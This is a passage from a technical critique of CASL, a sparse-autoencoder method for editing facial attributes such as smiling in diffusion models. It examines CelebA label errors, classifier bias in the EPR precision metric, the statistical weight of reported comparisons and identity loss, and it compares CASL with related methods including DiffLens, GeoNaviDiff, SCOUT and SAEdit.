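He et al. use a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for their main comparison. Its accuracy varies widely between attributes. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the group of faces with the attribute and the group without it, followed by the share of faces labelled with the attribute that the classifier recognises. The last two columns come from an audit by Wu et al., in which two people independently labelled the same 1,000 CelebA images. The audit also used 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces to check whether CelebA labels the same face consistently.

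| Attribute | Balanced accuracy | Labelled faces recognised | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Conflicts in 5,068 duplicate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth Slightly Open | 94.3% | 93.6% | 17 | 178 |
| No Beard | 93.4% | 97.8% | 34 | 119 |
| Smiling | 93.4% | 91.9% | 141 | 196 |
| Blond Hair | 91.4% | 84.8% | 101 | 112 |
| High Cheekbones | 88.0% | 85.5% | 512 | 343 |
| Young | 82.6% | 95.1% | 169 | 190 |
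| Big Nose | 76.8% | 63.8% | 286 | 343 |
| Narrow Eyes | 64.5% | 31.5% | 394 | 280 |

The classifier detects smiles reasonably well, but it misses more than two thirds of the faces labelled Narrow Eyes. Its ordinary accuracy for that attribute is 87.8%, which is high only because most faces do not have the label. If a smile edit narrows the eyes and the classifier's output hardly changes, EPR misses the side effect and the edit looks more precise than it is. Big Lips, Oval Face, Pointy Nose and Wearing Necklace also have balanced accuracies below 70%.

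EPR depends on the classifier's logit moving when the attribute changes, so a classifier can still be useful even if a badly placed threshold makes it inaccurate. However, He and colleagues found that EPR varied substantially between four classifiers, and they recommend using it only to compare edits scored by the same one.

High accuracy can also be misleading. The classifier gets High Cheekbones right 88% of the time, although the two annotators agreed on only about half the images, no better than chance. The label's correlation with Smiling may explain this. Each label applies to roughly half of CelebA's faces, and copying the Smiling label would give the right answer for High Cheekbones about 84% of the time. The High Cheekbones score may therefore largely measure smiling, in which case EPR would count an intended change in smiling as a side effect.

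The reverse error also occurs. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes an informal test with new photographs and a different classifier, trained on CelebA-HQ. The classifier labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. An edit might therefore get a high Smiling score partly by changing the cheeks. The test used very few photographs, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often.

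Gender affects several classifiers in a similar way. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CelebA-HQ and mapped which parts of each picture influenced each output. They scored the overlap between two maps from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The Wearing Lipstick map scored 0.94 against the Male map, and covered the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth. The Blond Hair map scored 0.72 against the Male map, and the Wavy Hair map 0.65. Weakening the correlation with Male in the training images lowered the overlap for Wavy Hair but made no significant difference for Blond Hair. The researchers suspect that an unlabelled property connects Blond Hair with Male.

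Overlapping maps do not prove that two outputs use the same features. The maps for Eyeglasses and Male overlapped at 0.86, but a follow-up indicated that the classifiers were using different features around the eyes. The evidence for lipstick is more direct, because *StyleSpace Analysis* shows classifiers that fail to recognise lipstick on men and grey hair on women. The paper therefore uses the change in a logit rather than its sign, as EPR does. This removes a constant bias, but the lipstick logit may still change when an edit makes a man's face more feminine, even if there is no lipstick in the picture. The paper also warns that classifiers give unexpected outputs when an edit is so strong that the face no longer looks real.

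### Errors in the labels

Classifiers learn from CelebA's labels. Little is known about how these labels were made, beyond the dataset creators' statement that a professional labelling company produced them. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, two people agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For these 12, the auditors agreed on correct labels for a larger sample and compared them with CelebA's.

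Error rates often differed between faces with a label and faces without it. Of the faces without the No Beard label, which should have beards, 39% had none. Of the faces without the Mouth Slightly Open label, 21% had an open mouth, but only 2% of the faces with the label had a closed one. Some of these errors depend on definitions, such as whether short stubble counts as a beard. The audit did not estimate error rates for Smiling, Young, Big Nose or Blond Hair, because the annotators were not consistent enough to establish correct answers.

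The two photographs in a duplicate pair show the same expression, so if their Smiling labels conflict, one must be wrong. The labels conflict in 196 of 5,068 pairs, so at least 1.9% of these labels are wrong, and a classifier that always gives both copies the same answer can reach at most 98.1% accuracy on them. CASL's 16 dimensions reached 99.3% on Smiling. That result comes from a different sample, so it doesn't contradict this limit, but it adds to the doubts about that test.

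Two other audits give error rates of about 15%, but one counts individual labels and the other counts images with labelling errors. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), human evaluators judged 85% of CelebA's individual labels correct. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports that a careful review of 100 random images from a subset of CelebA found labelling errors in about 15 of them, and that the No Beard label was often missing. If 15% of all labels were wrong independently of one another, only about one image in 700 would have all 40 labels correct. The second review must therefore have been much more lenient, covered fewer labels, or both.

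Random label errors mostly make a classifier less confident, which shrinks its logits. Systematic errors are worse because a classifier can learn them. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found that the label errors in Mouth Slightly Open are correlated with the labels Smiling, High Cheekbones and Blurry. A classifier trained on the original labels may therefore change its Mouth Slightly Open score when a face starts to smile, even if the lips stay in place. Wu and colleagues have published corrected labels for this attribute, and a network trained on them in the *ProbLog4Fairness* experiments did about 10% better on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. Retraining the classifier on the corrected labels would be a simple way to check how much of the apparent side effect on the mouth comes from the labels.

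## What single-dimension edits did to CelebA-HQ faces

He and colleagues edited five attributes in CelebA-HQ photographs: Smiling, Big Nose, Young, Beards and Blond Hair. For each attribute they drew 32 photographs at random from the test split and edited only the top-ranked dimension. They ran five other editing methods for comparison:

- BoundaryDiffusion pushes the h-space activation and the noisy image across a boundary between pictures with the attribute and pictures without it.
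- Asyrp adds its trained shift to the h-space activation.
- Concept Slider adds a small set of trained weights to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general text-to-image model.
- MasaCtrl redraws the photograph in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a new prompt, while its attention layers reuse content from the original.
- SwiftEdit inverts the photograph in one step, redraws it in another, and confines the change to part of the picture.

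The last three use general text-to-image models at 512 by 512 pixels, while CASL and Asyrp use a face model at 256 by 256. The reconstruction baseline covers only the face model's inversion, so any detail the other models lose in inversion counts as a side effect of their edits. MasaCtrl's beard edits, for example, have an LPIPS distance of 0.741 from the original photograph, more than four times the baseline's 0.169, and the paper doesn't show how much of that distance comes from adding a beard.

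The random draw also means that many test faces already had the attribute. Judging from the classifiers' accuracy figures, about half of CelebA's test faces carry the Smiling label and about three quarters carry Young. If the CelebA-HQ test split is similar, about 24 of the 32 faces in the Young test were already young. CASL's shift grows with the dimension's existing activation, so if the Smiling dimension is more active in smiling faces, the edit may mostly widen existing smiles. The average change could then be large even if unsmiling faces barely changed. He and colleagues do not report results separately for faces with and without the attribute.

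### Precision compared with other methods

The main comparison uses the ResNet-18 classifier, and CASL has the highest EPR for every attribute.

| Attribute | No edit | Runner-up | CASL | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.679 | 3.359 ± 2.064 (SwiftEdit) | 4.465 ± 2.319 | 1.106 | 0.55 |
| Big Nose | 0.207 | 1.035 ± 0.775 (Concept Slider) | 1.060 ± 0.608 | 0.025 | 0.17 |
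| Young | 0.773 | 1.685 ± 1.220 (Asyrp) | 1.817 ± 1.117 | 0.132 | 0.29 |
| Beards | 0.763 | 2.059 ± 1.541 (MasaCtrl) | 2.161 ± 1.080 | 0.102 | 0.33 |
| Blond Hair | 0.110 | 1.302 ± 1.014 (SwiftEdit) | 1.386 ± 1.213 | 0.084 | 0.28 |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. It assumes that the ± values are standard deviations over the 32 images, which the paper does not state, and treats the two methods' results as independent:

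$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{CASL}}^2 + s_{\text{rival}}^2}{32}}$$

Here $s_{\text{CASL}}$ and $s_{\text{rival}}$ are the two spreads. The gap for Smiling is about two standard errors, which is borderline: chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The other four gaps are smaller than half a standard error and could easily be noise. Each method would need about 630 images for the gap on Young to reach two standard errors, and about 6,200 for the gap on Big Nose.

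If every method edited the same 32 faces, a paired comparison would be more sensitive, because a face that is hard for one method is probably hard for the others too. If the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the Smiling gap would be more than four standard errors, but no other gap would exceed about one. But if the ± values are already standard errors, even the Smiling gap is too small to distinguish from noise.

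CASL leads on all five attributes, which is less likely to be due to chance than a lead on any one of them. If CASL and the runner-up were equally good on each attribute, CASL would lead on all five with a probability of 1 in 32. This is some evidence for CASL, provided the classifier scores the methods fairly.

CASL's EPR is 33% above the runner-up's for Smiling, but only 8% above for Young and 6% for Blond Hair. These figures don't support the paper's claim that CASL improves most on attributes that are usually entangled with others, such as Young and Blond Hair.

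CASL differs much more clearly from the reconstruction baseline. Its EPR is at least 4.6 standard errors higher for every attribute, so the edits do more than reproduce inversion errors. But the Big Nose edit is still imprecise. Its EPR is 1.060, so the Big Nose score changed only about as much as the other 39 attribute scores did on average. Raw logits may understate this edit if Big Nose scores vary little between faces, but the result is still poor evidence of a dimension specific to noses.

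Asyrp is the most informative of the five comparison methods because it works in the same layer as CASL and also learns from a CLIP loss. If Asyrp's shift includes irrelevant directions, as He and colleagues suppose, leaving those directions out should raise EPR. CASL scores higher than Asyrp on all five attributes, by 2.2 standard errors for Smiling, 1.4 for Beards and less than one for the other three.

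The Asyrp baseline may have been at a disadvantage, however. He and colleagues trained it on 100 images, whereas Kwon and colleagues used 1,000, the same number used for CASL's concept map. Asyrp's listed loss weights also give the pixel term three times the weight of the CLIP term, the reverse of CASL's ratio. The effect of this difference is hard to predict because the two programs may scale these terms differently.

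### The same edits with other classifiers

In the appendix, He and colleagues rescore the edits with three more classifiers. MobileNetV2 and VGG16 are convolutional networks like ResNet-18, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and compares them. The table lists the EPR of CASL and of the best other method, with the higher first.

| Attribute | MobileNetV2 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
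|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | SwiftEdit 4.516, CASL 3.237 | SwiftEdit 4.684, CASL 3.628 | SwiftEdit 2.426, CASL 2.371 |
| Big Nose | Concept Slider 1.381, CASL 1.261 | CASL 0.902, Concept Slider 0.896 | CASL 1.573, MasaCtrl 1.279 |
| Young | Asyrp 1.808, CASL 1.799 | Asyrp 1.718, CASL 1.653 | Concept Slider 1.331, CASL 1.196 |
| Beards | SwiftEdit 2.167, CASL 1.952 | SwiftEdit 2.222, CASL 2.101 | MasaCtrl 1.589, CASL 1.176 |

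SwiftEdit leads on Smiling with all three other classifiers. With MobileNetV2, it leads CASL by 2.8 standard errors, estimated as before, which is stronger evidence than CASL's lead with ResNet-18. The choice of classifier can therefore reverse the result for Smiling, and a standard error computed from one classifier's scores doesn't include this variation.

CASL leads in only two of these 12 comparisons, both for Big Nose. One of the two is hardly a success, because CASL's EPR with VGG16 is 0.902, slightly below the 0.907 of the unedited regeneration. For Blond Hair, CASL leads clearly with VGG16 (1.461 against Asyrp's 1.132) but comes third with ViT-B/16.

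Accuracy is no reason to prefer ResNet-18. Its balanced accuracy on Smiling is 93.4%, compared with 93.2% for MobileNetV2 and 93.6% for VGG16, and VGG16 has the highest average over all 40 attributes. Ignoring ViT-B/16 is easier to justify, because it reaches only 90.9% on Smiling and He and colleagues describe its EPR scores as often unstable or uninformative. Leaving it out would remove CASL's worst results in the table, fifth place out of six for both Young and Beards, but also the more convincing of CASL's two leads.

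CASL still does well overall, with an average rank of 2.5 out of 6 in the 12 comparisons, about the same as SwiftEdit's 2.4 and better than Asyrp's 3.2. These ranks support describing CASL's edits as among the more precise, but not as the most precise. CASL's advantage over Asyrp on Smiling and Young also disappears with MobileNetV2 and VGG16, which weakens the argument that isolating one sparse dimension removes Asyrp's side effects.

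He and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise comparing EPRs only within one classifier. This accounts for differences in scale, but it can't show which method is more precise when the ranking itself depends on the classifier.

The precision of *SwiftEdit* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) has a different source. SwiftEdit compares the source prompt with the edit prompt to estimate a mask of the region that should change, then uses the mask to limit the edit's effect elsewhere. A separate branch feeds features of the original photograph into the generator. None of this requires an internal dimension for smiling, so a high EPR can come from the way a method restrains its edits and does not by itself show that the method has found the model's representation of the attribute.

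### Ratings by ten people

People's judgments could help decide which classifier to believe. In the rating study, the ten participants did not know which method had produced each picture. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the description, where 10 was best, and for how much the person's identity had changed, where 10 was worst and meant a completely different person.

He and colleagues report that human ratings broadly agree with EPR, but they give the figures only in a separate supplementary file. They do not state how many pictures each person rated, how far the raters agreed, or which classifier's EPR they compared with the ratings. For Smiling, CASL ranks first under ResNet-18 but third under VGG16, where SwiftEdit ranks first, so the ratings cannot match both orders.

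Kwon and colleagues published a larger study in which 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, an earlier method that retrains the whole model, on 40 sets of images. For ordinary facial attributes, participants chose Asyrp's attribute change as the more natural one 88% of the time. Direct choices also avoid differences in how people use a ten-point scale. A similar test of CASL against SwiftEdit and Asyrp, with smile edits of equal strength, would be more informative than a fifth classifier.

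### Changes in identity

He and colleagues write that the edits leave "identity, background, and pose largely unchanged". CASL's edit lowers ArcFace similarity, a test of the identity claim, from the baseline's 0.943 to 0.566 for Smiling and 0.387 for Young.

| ArcFace similarity | Young | Beards | Blond Hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| CASL | 0.387 | 0.562 | 0.686 |
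| Asyrp | 0.306 | 0.294 | 0.409 |
| BoundaryDiffusion | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| Concept Slider | 0.646 | 0.542 | 0.544 |
| SwiftEdit | 0.357 | 0.422 | 0.387 |
| MasaCtrl | 0.266 | 0.171 | 0.169 |

These drops are large for a measure designed to ignore much of the variation between photographs of the same person. Inversion explains little of them, since the baseline includes the same inversion. CASL also does not always preserve identity best. For Young, it ranks third, well behind Concept Slider and BoundaryDiffusion.

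In *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used three methods to edit portraits from SDXL, a text-to-image model, and also measured identity with ArcFace. The similarities were 0.50 to 0.70 for smile edits and 0.43 to 0.72 for edits that made people look old. CASL's 0.566 for Smiling falls within the first range, while its 0.387 for Young is below the second. The comparison is loose because Ye and colleagues started from generated faces and changed age in the opposite direction.

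Ye and colleagues suggest that ageing is more entangled with identity than smiling or make-up, the other attributes they tested. The 0.387 for Young could therefore reflect a real change of age. This explanation works less well for Smiling, because a person remains recognisable when they smile. CelebA could supply smiling and unsmiling photographs of the same celebrity, and the ArcFace similarity between them would be a useful reference. If those pairs typically score 0.6, the smile edit changes identity hardly more than a real smile does, but if they score 0.8, the edit changes something else as well.

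The loss of identity also varies between faces. For Beards, the standard deviation of CASL's ArcFace similarity is 0.260, the largest of any method for that attribute. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about one face in six has a similarity below 0.30. Adding a beard might change women's faces more than men's, and a random sample of CelebA-HQ includes many women, but the paper does not separate the results for women and men.

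Even so, the Beards edits provide the best evidence that CASL has fewer side effects than Asyrp. The two methods' edits match the description about equally well, with CLIP-Scores of 0.211 for CASL and 0.206 for Asyrp. But CASL's edits preserve identity much better (0.562 against 0.294) and stay closer to the original image (LPIPS distance of 0.233 against 0.353). Both differences are about five standard errors or more. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) also reports that Asyrp sometimes changes a person's identity considerably when reddening the lips.

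CASL's advantage is harder to interpret for Blond Hair. It keeps far more of the person's identity than Asyrp does, but its CLIP-Score is lower (0.170 against 0.186), so its edits may be weaker. BoundaryDiffusion has the same problem with Beards. Its identity score (0.550) nearly equals CASL's, but its CLIP-Score (0.134) is not far above the score for no edit (0.112), which suggests that it added little beard.

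### Stronger edits

He and colleagues also varied the strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 192. When they edited only the top dimension, EPR stayed roughly constant over a wide range of strengths for most attributes. For Smiling, they plotted the two parts of EPR separately. The target change and the average non-target change both grew with $\alpha$, while their ratio hardly changed. They attribute this stability to the "high semantic purity" of the selected dimensions.

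A direction that mixes several attributes would give the same result if the classifier's scores respond about linearly. Suppose that each unit of strength changes the target's logit by $a$ and the logit of non-target attribute $j$ by $b_j$. With 39 non-target attributes,

$$\text{EPR}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha\,|a|}{\frac{1}{39}\sum_{j}\alpha\,|b_j|} = \frac{|a|}{\frac{1}{39}\sum_{j}|b_j|}$$

The strength cancels out of the EPR. For example, suppose a direction changes the target by 0.04 per unit of strength and the other attributes by 0.02 on average. The changes are 2.56 and 1.28 at a strength of 64, and 5.12 and 2.56 at 128, so the EPR is 2 at both strengths. A purer direction with the same effect on the target but an average side effect of 0.004 would have an EPR of 10 at both strengths, so its curve would be higher but still flat.

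Edits of this kind often produce gradual changes. Asyrp's shift does so even in the negative direction, for which Kwon and colleagues had not trained it. In *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, strengths from −40 to 40 controlled the size of changes to the gaze, lips, eyebrows and smile, and negative values produced the opposite change. The evidence in both papers is example images, which do not establish that classifier logits respond linearly. But EPR can be constant without strict linearity, because the target and non-target changes could level off in proportion at high strengths, which would leave their ratio the same.

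He and colleagues treat it as a sign of entanglement that Asyrp's side effects grow with edit strength, but CASL's side effects also grow with edit strength. Showing a real difference would require plotting both methods' EPR against the size of the target change and comparing the heights of the curves. A third curve for a random direction would be useful, since Kwon and colleagues found that random shifts three times the size of a smile shift also produce various visible changes in realistic faces.

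The flat curve rules out some problems. If stronger edits damaged the face or introduced a new side effect, the non-target changes would probably grow faster than the target change and EPR would fall. EPR does not fall for most attributes, so the single-dimension result doesn't depend on choosing a particular edit strength. With no edit, EPR for Smiling is 0.679, so the curve must rise before it flattens, as the effect of the edit outgrows the errors from inversion.

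### More dimensions

He and colleagues compared edits to the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. At a fixed strength, EPR for Smiling fell steadily as they added dimensions. When they edited more than one dimension, EPR also fell as the strength increased. They conclude that additional dimensions bring in unrelated information and that editing only one gives the most precise result.

Unrelated information could explain why EPR is lower with more dimensions, but not why it falls as the edit gets stronger. If responses were linear, a 16-dimension edit would have a lower EPR, but that EPR would be the same at every strength. The fall means that the target change is levelling off, the side effects are accelerating, or both.

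The size of the edit is a likely reason. Each extra dimension adds another shift at the same strength, so the total shift gets longer. If 16 dimensions are equally active at one position and have columns of equal length, the total is 4 times as long as a single shift when the columns are at right angles, and 16 times as long when they all point the same way. At $\alpha = 128$, this would match a single-dimension edit at a strength of 512 to 2,048, but the single-dimension tests stopped at 192. The actual increase is probably smaller, because lower-ranked columns are shorter and the dimensions are not all active in the same places. Still, the experiment changes both the size of the edit and the number of dimensions.

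A fairer test would lower the edit strength as dimensions are added, so that the Smiling score always changes by the same amount. If EPR still fell, the extra dimensions would be less specific to smiling than the first. If EPR stayed level or rose, the reported decline would have come from oversized edits. The second outcome is plausible because the concept map's columns were trained together, and one column may cancel another's side effects.

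This question matters more because, in the classification test, one dimension detected smiles much less well than 16 did. He et al. interpret the lower-ranked dimensions as "complementary semantic cues" in that test and as a source of entanglement in the editing test. Both can be true, because a dimension may help detect a smile even if editing with its column has side effects. But an edit doesn't have to be restricted to one dimension to be precise. Asyrp's shift can use all 512 channels at every position, and its EPR for Smiling is higher than that of CASL's single-dimension edit when measured with two of the four classifiers.

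## Face edits with directions found in other ways

CASL combines a sparse code, supervision from CLIP and an edit to a single dimension. Other researchers have changed many of the same facial attributes using only some of these components. Their methods differ mainly in how they name a direction. Researchers can name it by looking at what it does, comparing labelled faces, taking the name from another network, or assigning the name before training. Comparing these methods helps to show which component makes an edit clean.

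### Directions without a sparse code

Haas and colleagues found directions in the bottleneck of a face model trained on CelebA. They didn't use a sparse autoencoder, and their simplest method doesn't need labels. They generated random faces, recorded the bottleneck activations at every time step and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Several of these directions changed pose, smile, gender or age, and the researchers named them by looking at the edited faces. Random directions of the same length made only minor changes. This method can't search for a chosen attribute, and smiling was the only change it found that stayed within one region of the face.

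To find directions for chosen attributes, they had a classifier score generated faces for the 40 CelebA attributes. For each attribute they took the faces with the highest and lowest scores and averaged the difference in their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(q_i^{+} - q_i^{-}\big)$$

Here $q_i^{+}$ and $q_i^{-}$ are the activations of a face with the attribute and a face without it. This direction follows a difference that exists between ordinary faces, whereas CASL trains its direction until CLIP registers a smile. But it also includes everything else that differs between the two groups. If people with glasses are older on average, the glasses direction will also add age. To correct this, Haas and colleagues subtract the part of the direction that lies along the unwanted one:

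$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

For example, if the glasses direction is $(1, 0.5)$ and the age direction is $(0, 1)$, the corrected glasses direction is $(1, 0)$.

The correction was tested on five attributes. CLIP scored 100 random faces before and after each edit, and the experiment was repeated ten times. The table compares the change in the target score with the average change in the other four scores, which gives a ratio similar to EPR.

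| Edit | Target / others, original | Ratio | Target / others, corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 / 0.19 | 1.4 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 2.7 |
| Glasses | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 1.9 |
| Age | 0.74 / 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.59 / 0.15 | 3.9 |
| Gender | 0.66 / 0.34 | 2.0 | 0.39 / 0.09 | 4.3 |
| Hat | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.44 / 0.05 | 8.8 |

With the original directions, the smile edit changed the gender score more than the smile score (0.31 against 0.26). After the correction, every edit changed its target score the most, and all five ratios rose by at least 70%. These ratios are not comparable with CASL's EPRs, which use a different classifier and 39 non-target attributes.

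The correction removes only the side effects that someone has listed, so a smile direction corrected for age and gender might still add make-up. Also, two directions at right angles in activation space can affect the same attribute in the picture, because the rest of the network is not linear. The corrected smile edit still changed the glasses score by 0.20.

Sun and colleagues' GeoNaviDiff takes named controls from StyleGAN2, another image generator, in which single channels often control one visible feature. An automatic procedure groups channels with similar effects, and a vision-language model or a person keeps the groups that make sense. To transfer a control to h-space, the researchers use StyleGAN2 to make two versions of a real photograph, a plain reconstruction and one with a single channel changed. They add the same noise to the photograph and both versions, then record the diffusion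 model's bottleneck activation for each. Both versions contain the same reconstruction errors, so the difference between their activations isolates the effect of the channel. Comparing the changed version with the photograph would mix those errors into the direction.

A small network then learns to predict this difference for any photograph, time step and control. The edit rotates the activation instead of adding a vector to it:

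$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \sin\theta\;u\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the predicted size of the change and $u$ is its direction, a vector of length 1 at a right angle to $h$. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, which avoids the mismatch with the skip connections that an added vector can cause.

On FFHQ, Sun and colleagues report a score of 0.08 for how much an edit changes other parts of the picture, while Asyrp scores 0.18. Their FID, which compares the overall statistics of edited and real pictures, is 26.8, and Asyrp's is 53.9. Lower is better for both scores, but neither shows which other attributes a smile edit changes.

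The single channel belongs to StyleGAN2, while the edit in the diffusion model can involve the whole bottleneck. This matters for CASL because it means an edit can be well isolated even if no single dimension of the diffusion model corresponds to the attribute.

### Sparse dimensions named after training

Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues edited single sparse dimensions in h-space before CASL. In *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they report that changing one neuron in the autoencoder's code at a single time step produces "meaningful feature changes" in the picture. Using one time step avoids the complications of CASL's repeated shifts, but a meaningful change can still involve several attributes.

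Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used labels to choose their dimensions. Their method, DiffLens, adjusts the balance of gender, age and race among generated faces. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 dimensions on the bottleneck of a face model trained on CelebA-HQ, allowing only 32 dimensions to be active at a time. An existing face classifier labelled generated pictures, and with these labels the researchers trained a second, simpler classifier that works on bottleneck activations. They then scored every sparse dimension by its contribution to the second classifier's output:

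$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + a(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,da$$

Here $s$ is the picture's sparse code, $s'$ is a reference code (all zeros for this face model), and $F$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to a label such as "male". The formula moves the code gradually from the reference to its actual value and adds up how strongly the probability responds to dimension $i$. Because the result is multiplied by the dimension's activation, the ranking doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations, unlike CASL's ranking by column length, which can.

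DiffLens edits the 30 dimensions with the highest total scores over 1,000 pictures. It multiplies each one by a factor $\beta$ and decodes the change:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in A} (\beta - 1)\,s_i\,d_i$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen dimensions and $d_i$ is the decoder column of dimension $i$. For gender, $\beta$ was between 1.4 and 1.5. This is close to the decoder-column control missing from CASL, and raising each dimension by 40–50% is a fairly modest change. It is good evidence that the autoencoder's own directions can influence gender in a face model, without a column trained to produce the effect. But Shi and colleagues change 30 dimensions together at every time step, so the result does not show what any one of them does.

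The researchers measured imbalance as the distance between the actual shares of each group and equal shares. For gender, it fell from 0.226, or roughly three men for every seven women, to 0.002. Because the factor $\beta$ is adjustable, this precise balance is little evidence of how clean the edit is. To check for side effects, they compared CLIP's vectors for the edited and unedited pictures and found an average cosine similarity of 0.948. They also show examples in which smiles and glasses remain after gender is changed, but they did not score individual non-target attributes.

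A dense shift based on Asyrp did practically as well as DiffLens on gender, with an imbalance of 0.003 and a similarity of 0.947. It failed to improve the balance of ages, where DiffLens reduced the imbalance from 0.592 to 0.401, but it did better on race, with an imbalance of 0.317 against 0.447 for DiffLens. The sparse code therefore showed no consistent advantage on these metrics, though Shi and colleagues found more visible artifacts with the dense shift.

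Shi and colleagues inspected the chosen dimensions by eye and found dimensions for short hair and a mustache among those linked to gender. A dimension for faces turned to the side was linked to both gender and age. They conclude in the supplement that gender is a compound concept and that the dimensions capture aspects of it, but not necessarily all of it. The same could be true of Smiling. A dimension for raised mouth corners would probably rank high in CASL and produce a convincing smile, but it would represent only part of the attribute.

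The DiffLens supplement also varies the number of edited dimensions. Similarity to the unedited picture rose from 0.945 with 10 dimensions to 0.948 with 30, and the gender balance hardly changed. In CASL's tests, precision fell as He and colleagues added dimensions. The two papers use different measures, but the DiffLens result supports the suspicion that CASL's precision fell partly because the whole edit got larger.

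DiffLens appeared in March 2025, ten months before CASL, and used labels to link sparse dimensions of a face model to human concepts, in the same layer that CASL uses. This makes it hard to defend the claim by He and colleagues that CASL is the first supervised alignment between internal representations and human concepts in diffusion models. Haas and colleagues had also used labels to find h-space directions in 2023, though without a sparse code.

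A narrower claim is more plausible. CASL may well be the first method to learn a linear map from a frozen sparse code to an edit of the bottleneck, since DiffLens uses supervision only to choose dimensions, while CASL also trains a new direction for each one. This difference is not clearly an advantage for interpretation, because neither method changes what the sparse dimensions respond to, and CASL's trained directions are the source of the circularity objection.

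### Single dimensions in face recognition

The closest parallel to CASL's one-dimension edit comes from work on face-recognition networks such as ArcFace, which turn a face into a list of 512 numbers called a template. In *SCOUT* (2026), Todorov, Rot and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 dimensions on templates from four such networks and looked for single dimensions that match a phrase.

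For each phrase, CLIP first ranks the photographs, and the researchers keep the 1,024 best and 1,024 worst matches. A dimension's selectivity is the share of the best matches in which it is active minus the share of the worst matches in which it is active. They keep the ten most selective dimensions, then require that CLIP also finds the concept in at least 80% of the 10,000 faces that activate the dimension most. The edit moves the template along the dimension's decoder column:

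$$x' = \frac{x + \alpha\,d}{\lVert x + \alpha\,d\rVert}$$

where $x$ is the template and $d$ is the decoder column, both of length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength. Because the shift does not depend on the dimension's current activation, it can add an attribute to a face in which the dimension was inactive. Separate networks turn the edited template back into a picture.

Todorov and colleagues avoid some of the circularity in CASL. They never train the direction to produce the attribute, and they use different phrases to choose a dimension and to score its edits. However, the same CLIP model does both, so the two steps are not fully separate. If CLIP associates baldness with old age, a dimension for old age could be chosen as "bald" and its edits could also score well for baldness.

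The results also show that how well a dimension detects an attribute can differ from how well it edits it. For baldness, selectivity ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across the four networks. For smiling, it was only 0.249 in the one network with a reported value. A classifier that predicts a smile whenever that dimension is active would be right about 62% of the time on the selected faces, even though they are clear cases. Yet smile edits across the four networks raised CLIP's score by up to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. This combination of a strong edit and a weak detector resembles CASL's result for Smiling, but here the direction came from the autoencoder itself.

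Todorov and colleagues report that the edits largely preserve identity, measured by the cosine similarity between the original and edited templates. But this similarity mostly reflects the chosen strength. If $d$ is at a right angle to $x$, the similarity is

$$\cos(x', x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

which gives 0.928 at $\alpha = 0.4$. The reported values for baldness at that strength are between 0.925 and 0.930. Nearly any direction would therefore have received the same identity score. Comparing the edited picture with the original photograph would be more informative, and so would scores for other attributes, which the tests do not include.

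### Sparse codes of the prompt

In text-to-image models, edits can also target the text encoder's output. The encoder converts the prompt into vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and the image network uses these vectors as it removes noise. Two methods train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors and leave the image network unchanged.

Ye and colleagues used the two text encoders of SDXL for the All-in-One Slider. Their autoencoder has 32,768 dimensions, of which at most 128 are active for each token. To add a smile, they encode the attribute's name, decode its active dimensions into a direction and add that direction to the prompt's vectors. One edit can therefore involve 128 dimensions, whose shared name is the phrase that activates them.

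A vision-language model rated the edits from 1 to 5, and ArcFace similarity measured how well they preserved identity. For smiling, a method that trains a separate direction for each attribute did better than the sparse code on both rating (4.40 against 4.26) and similarity (0.695 against 0.637). For old age, the ratings were nearly equal, but the sparse code preserved identity better (0.716 against 0.601).

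Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, instead compare pairs of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". Their autoencoder has 65,536 dimensions and works on the output of T5, a widely used text encoder, with about 300 dimensions active per token. For each prompt, they record the highest value that each dimension reaches on any token, and then take the ratio

$$R_i = \frac{m_i^{\text{target}}}{m_i^{\text{source}} + \epsilon}$$

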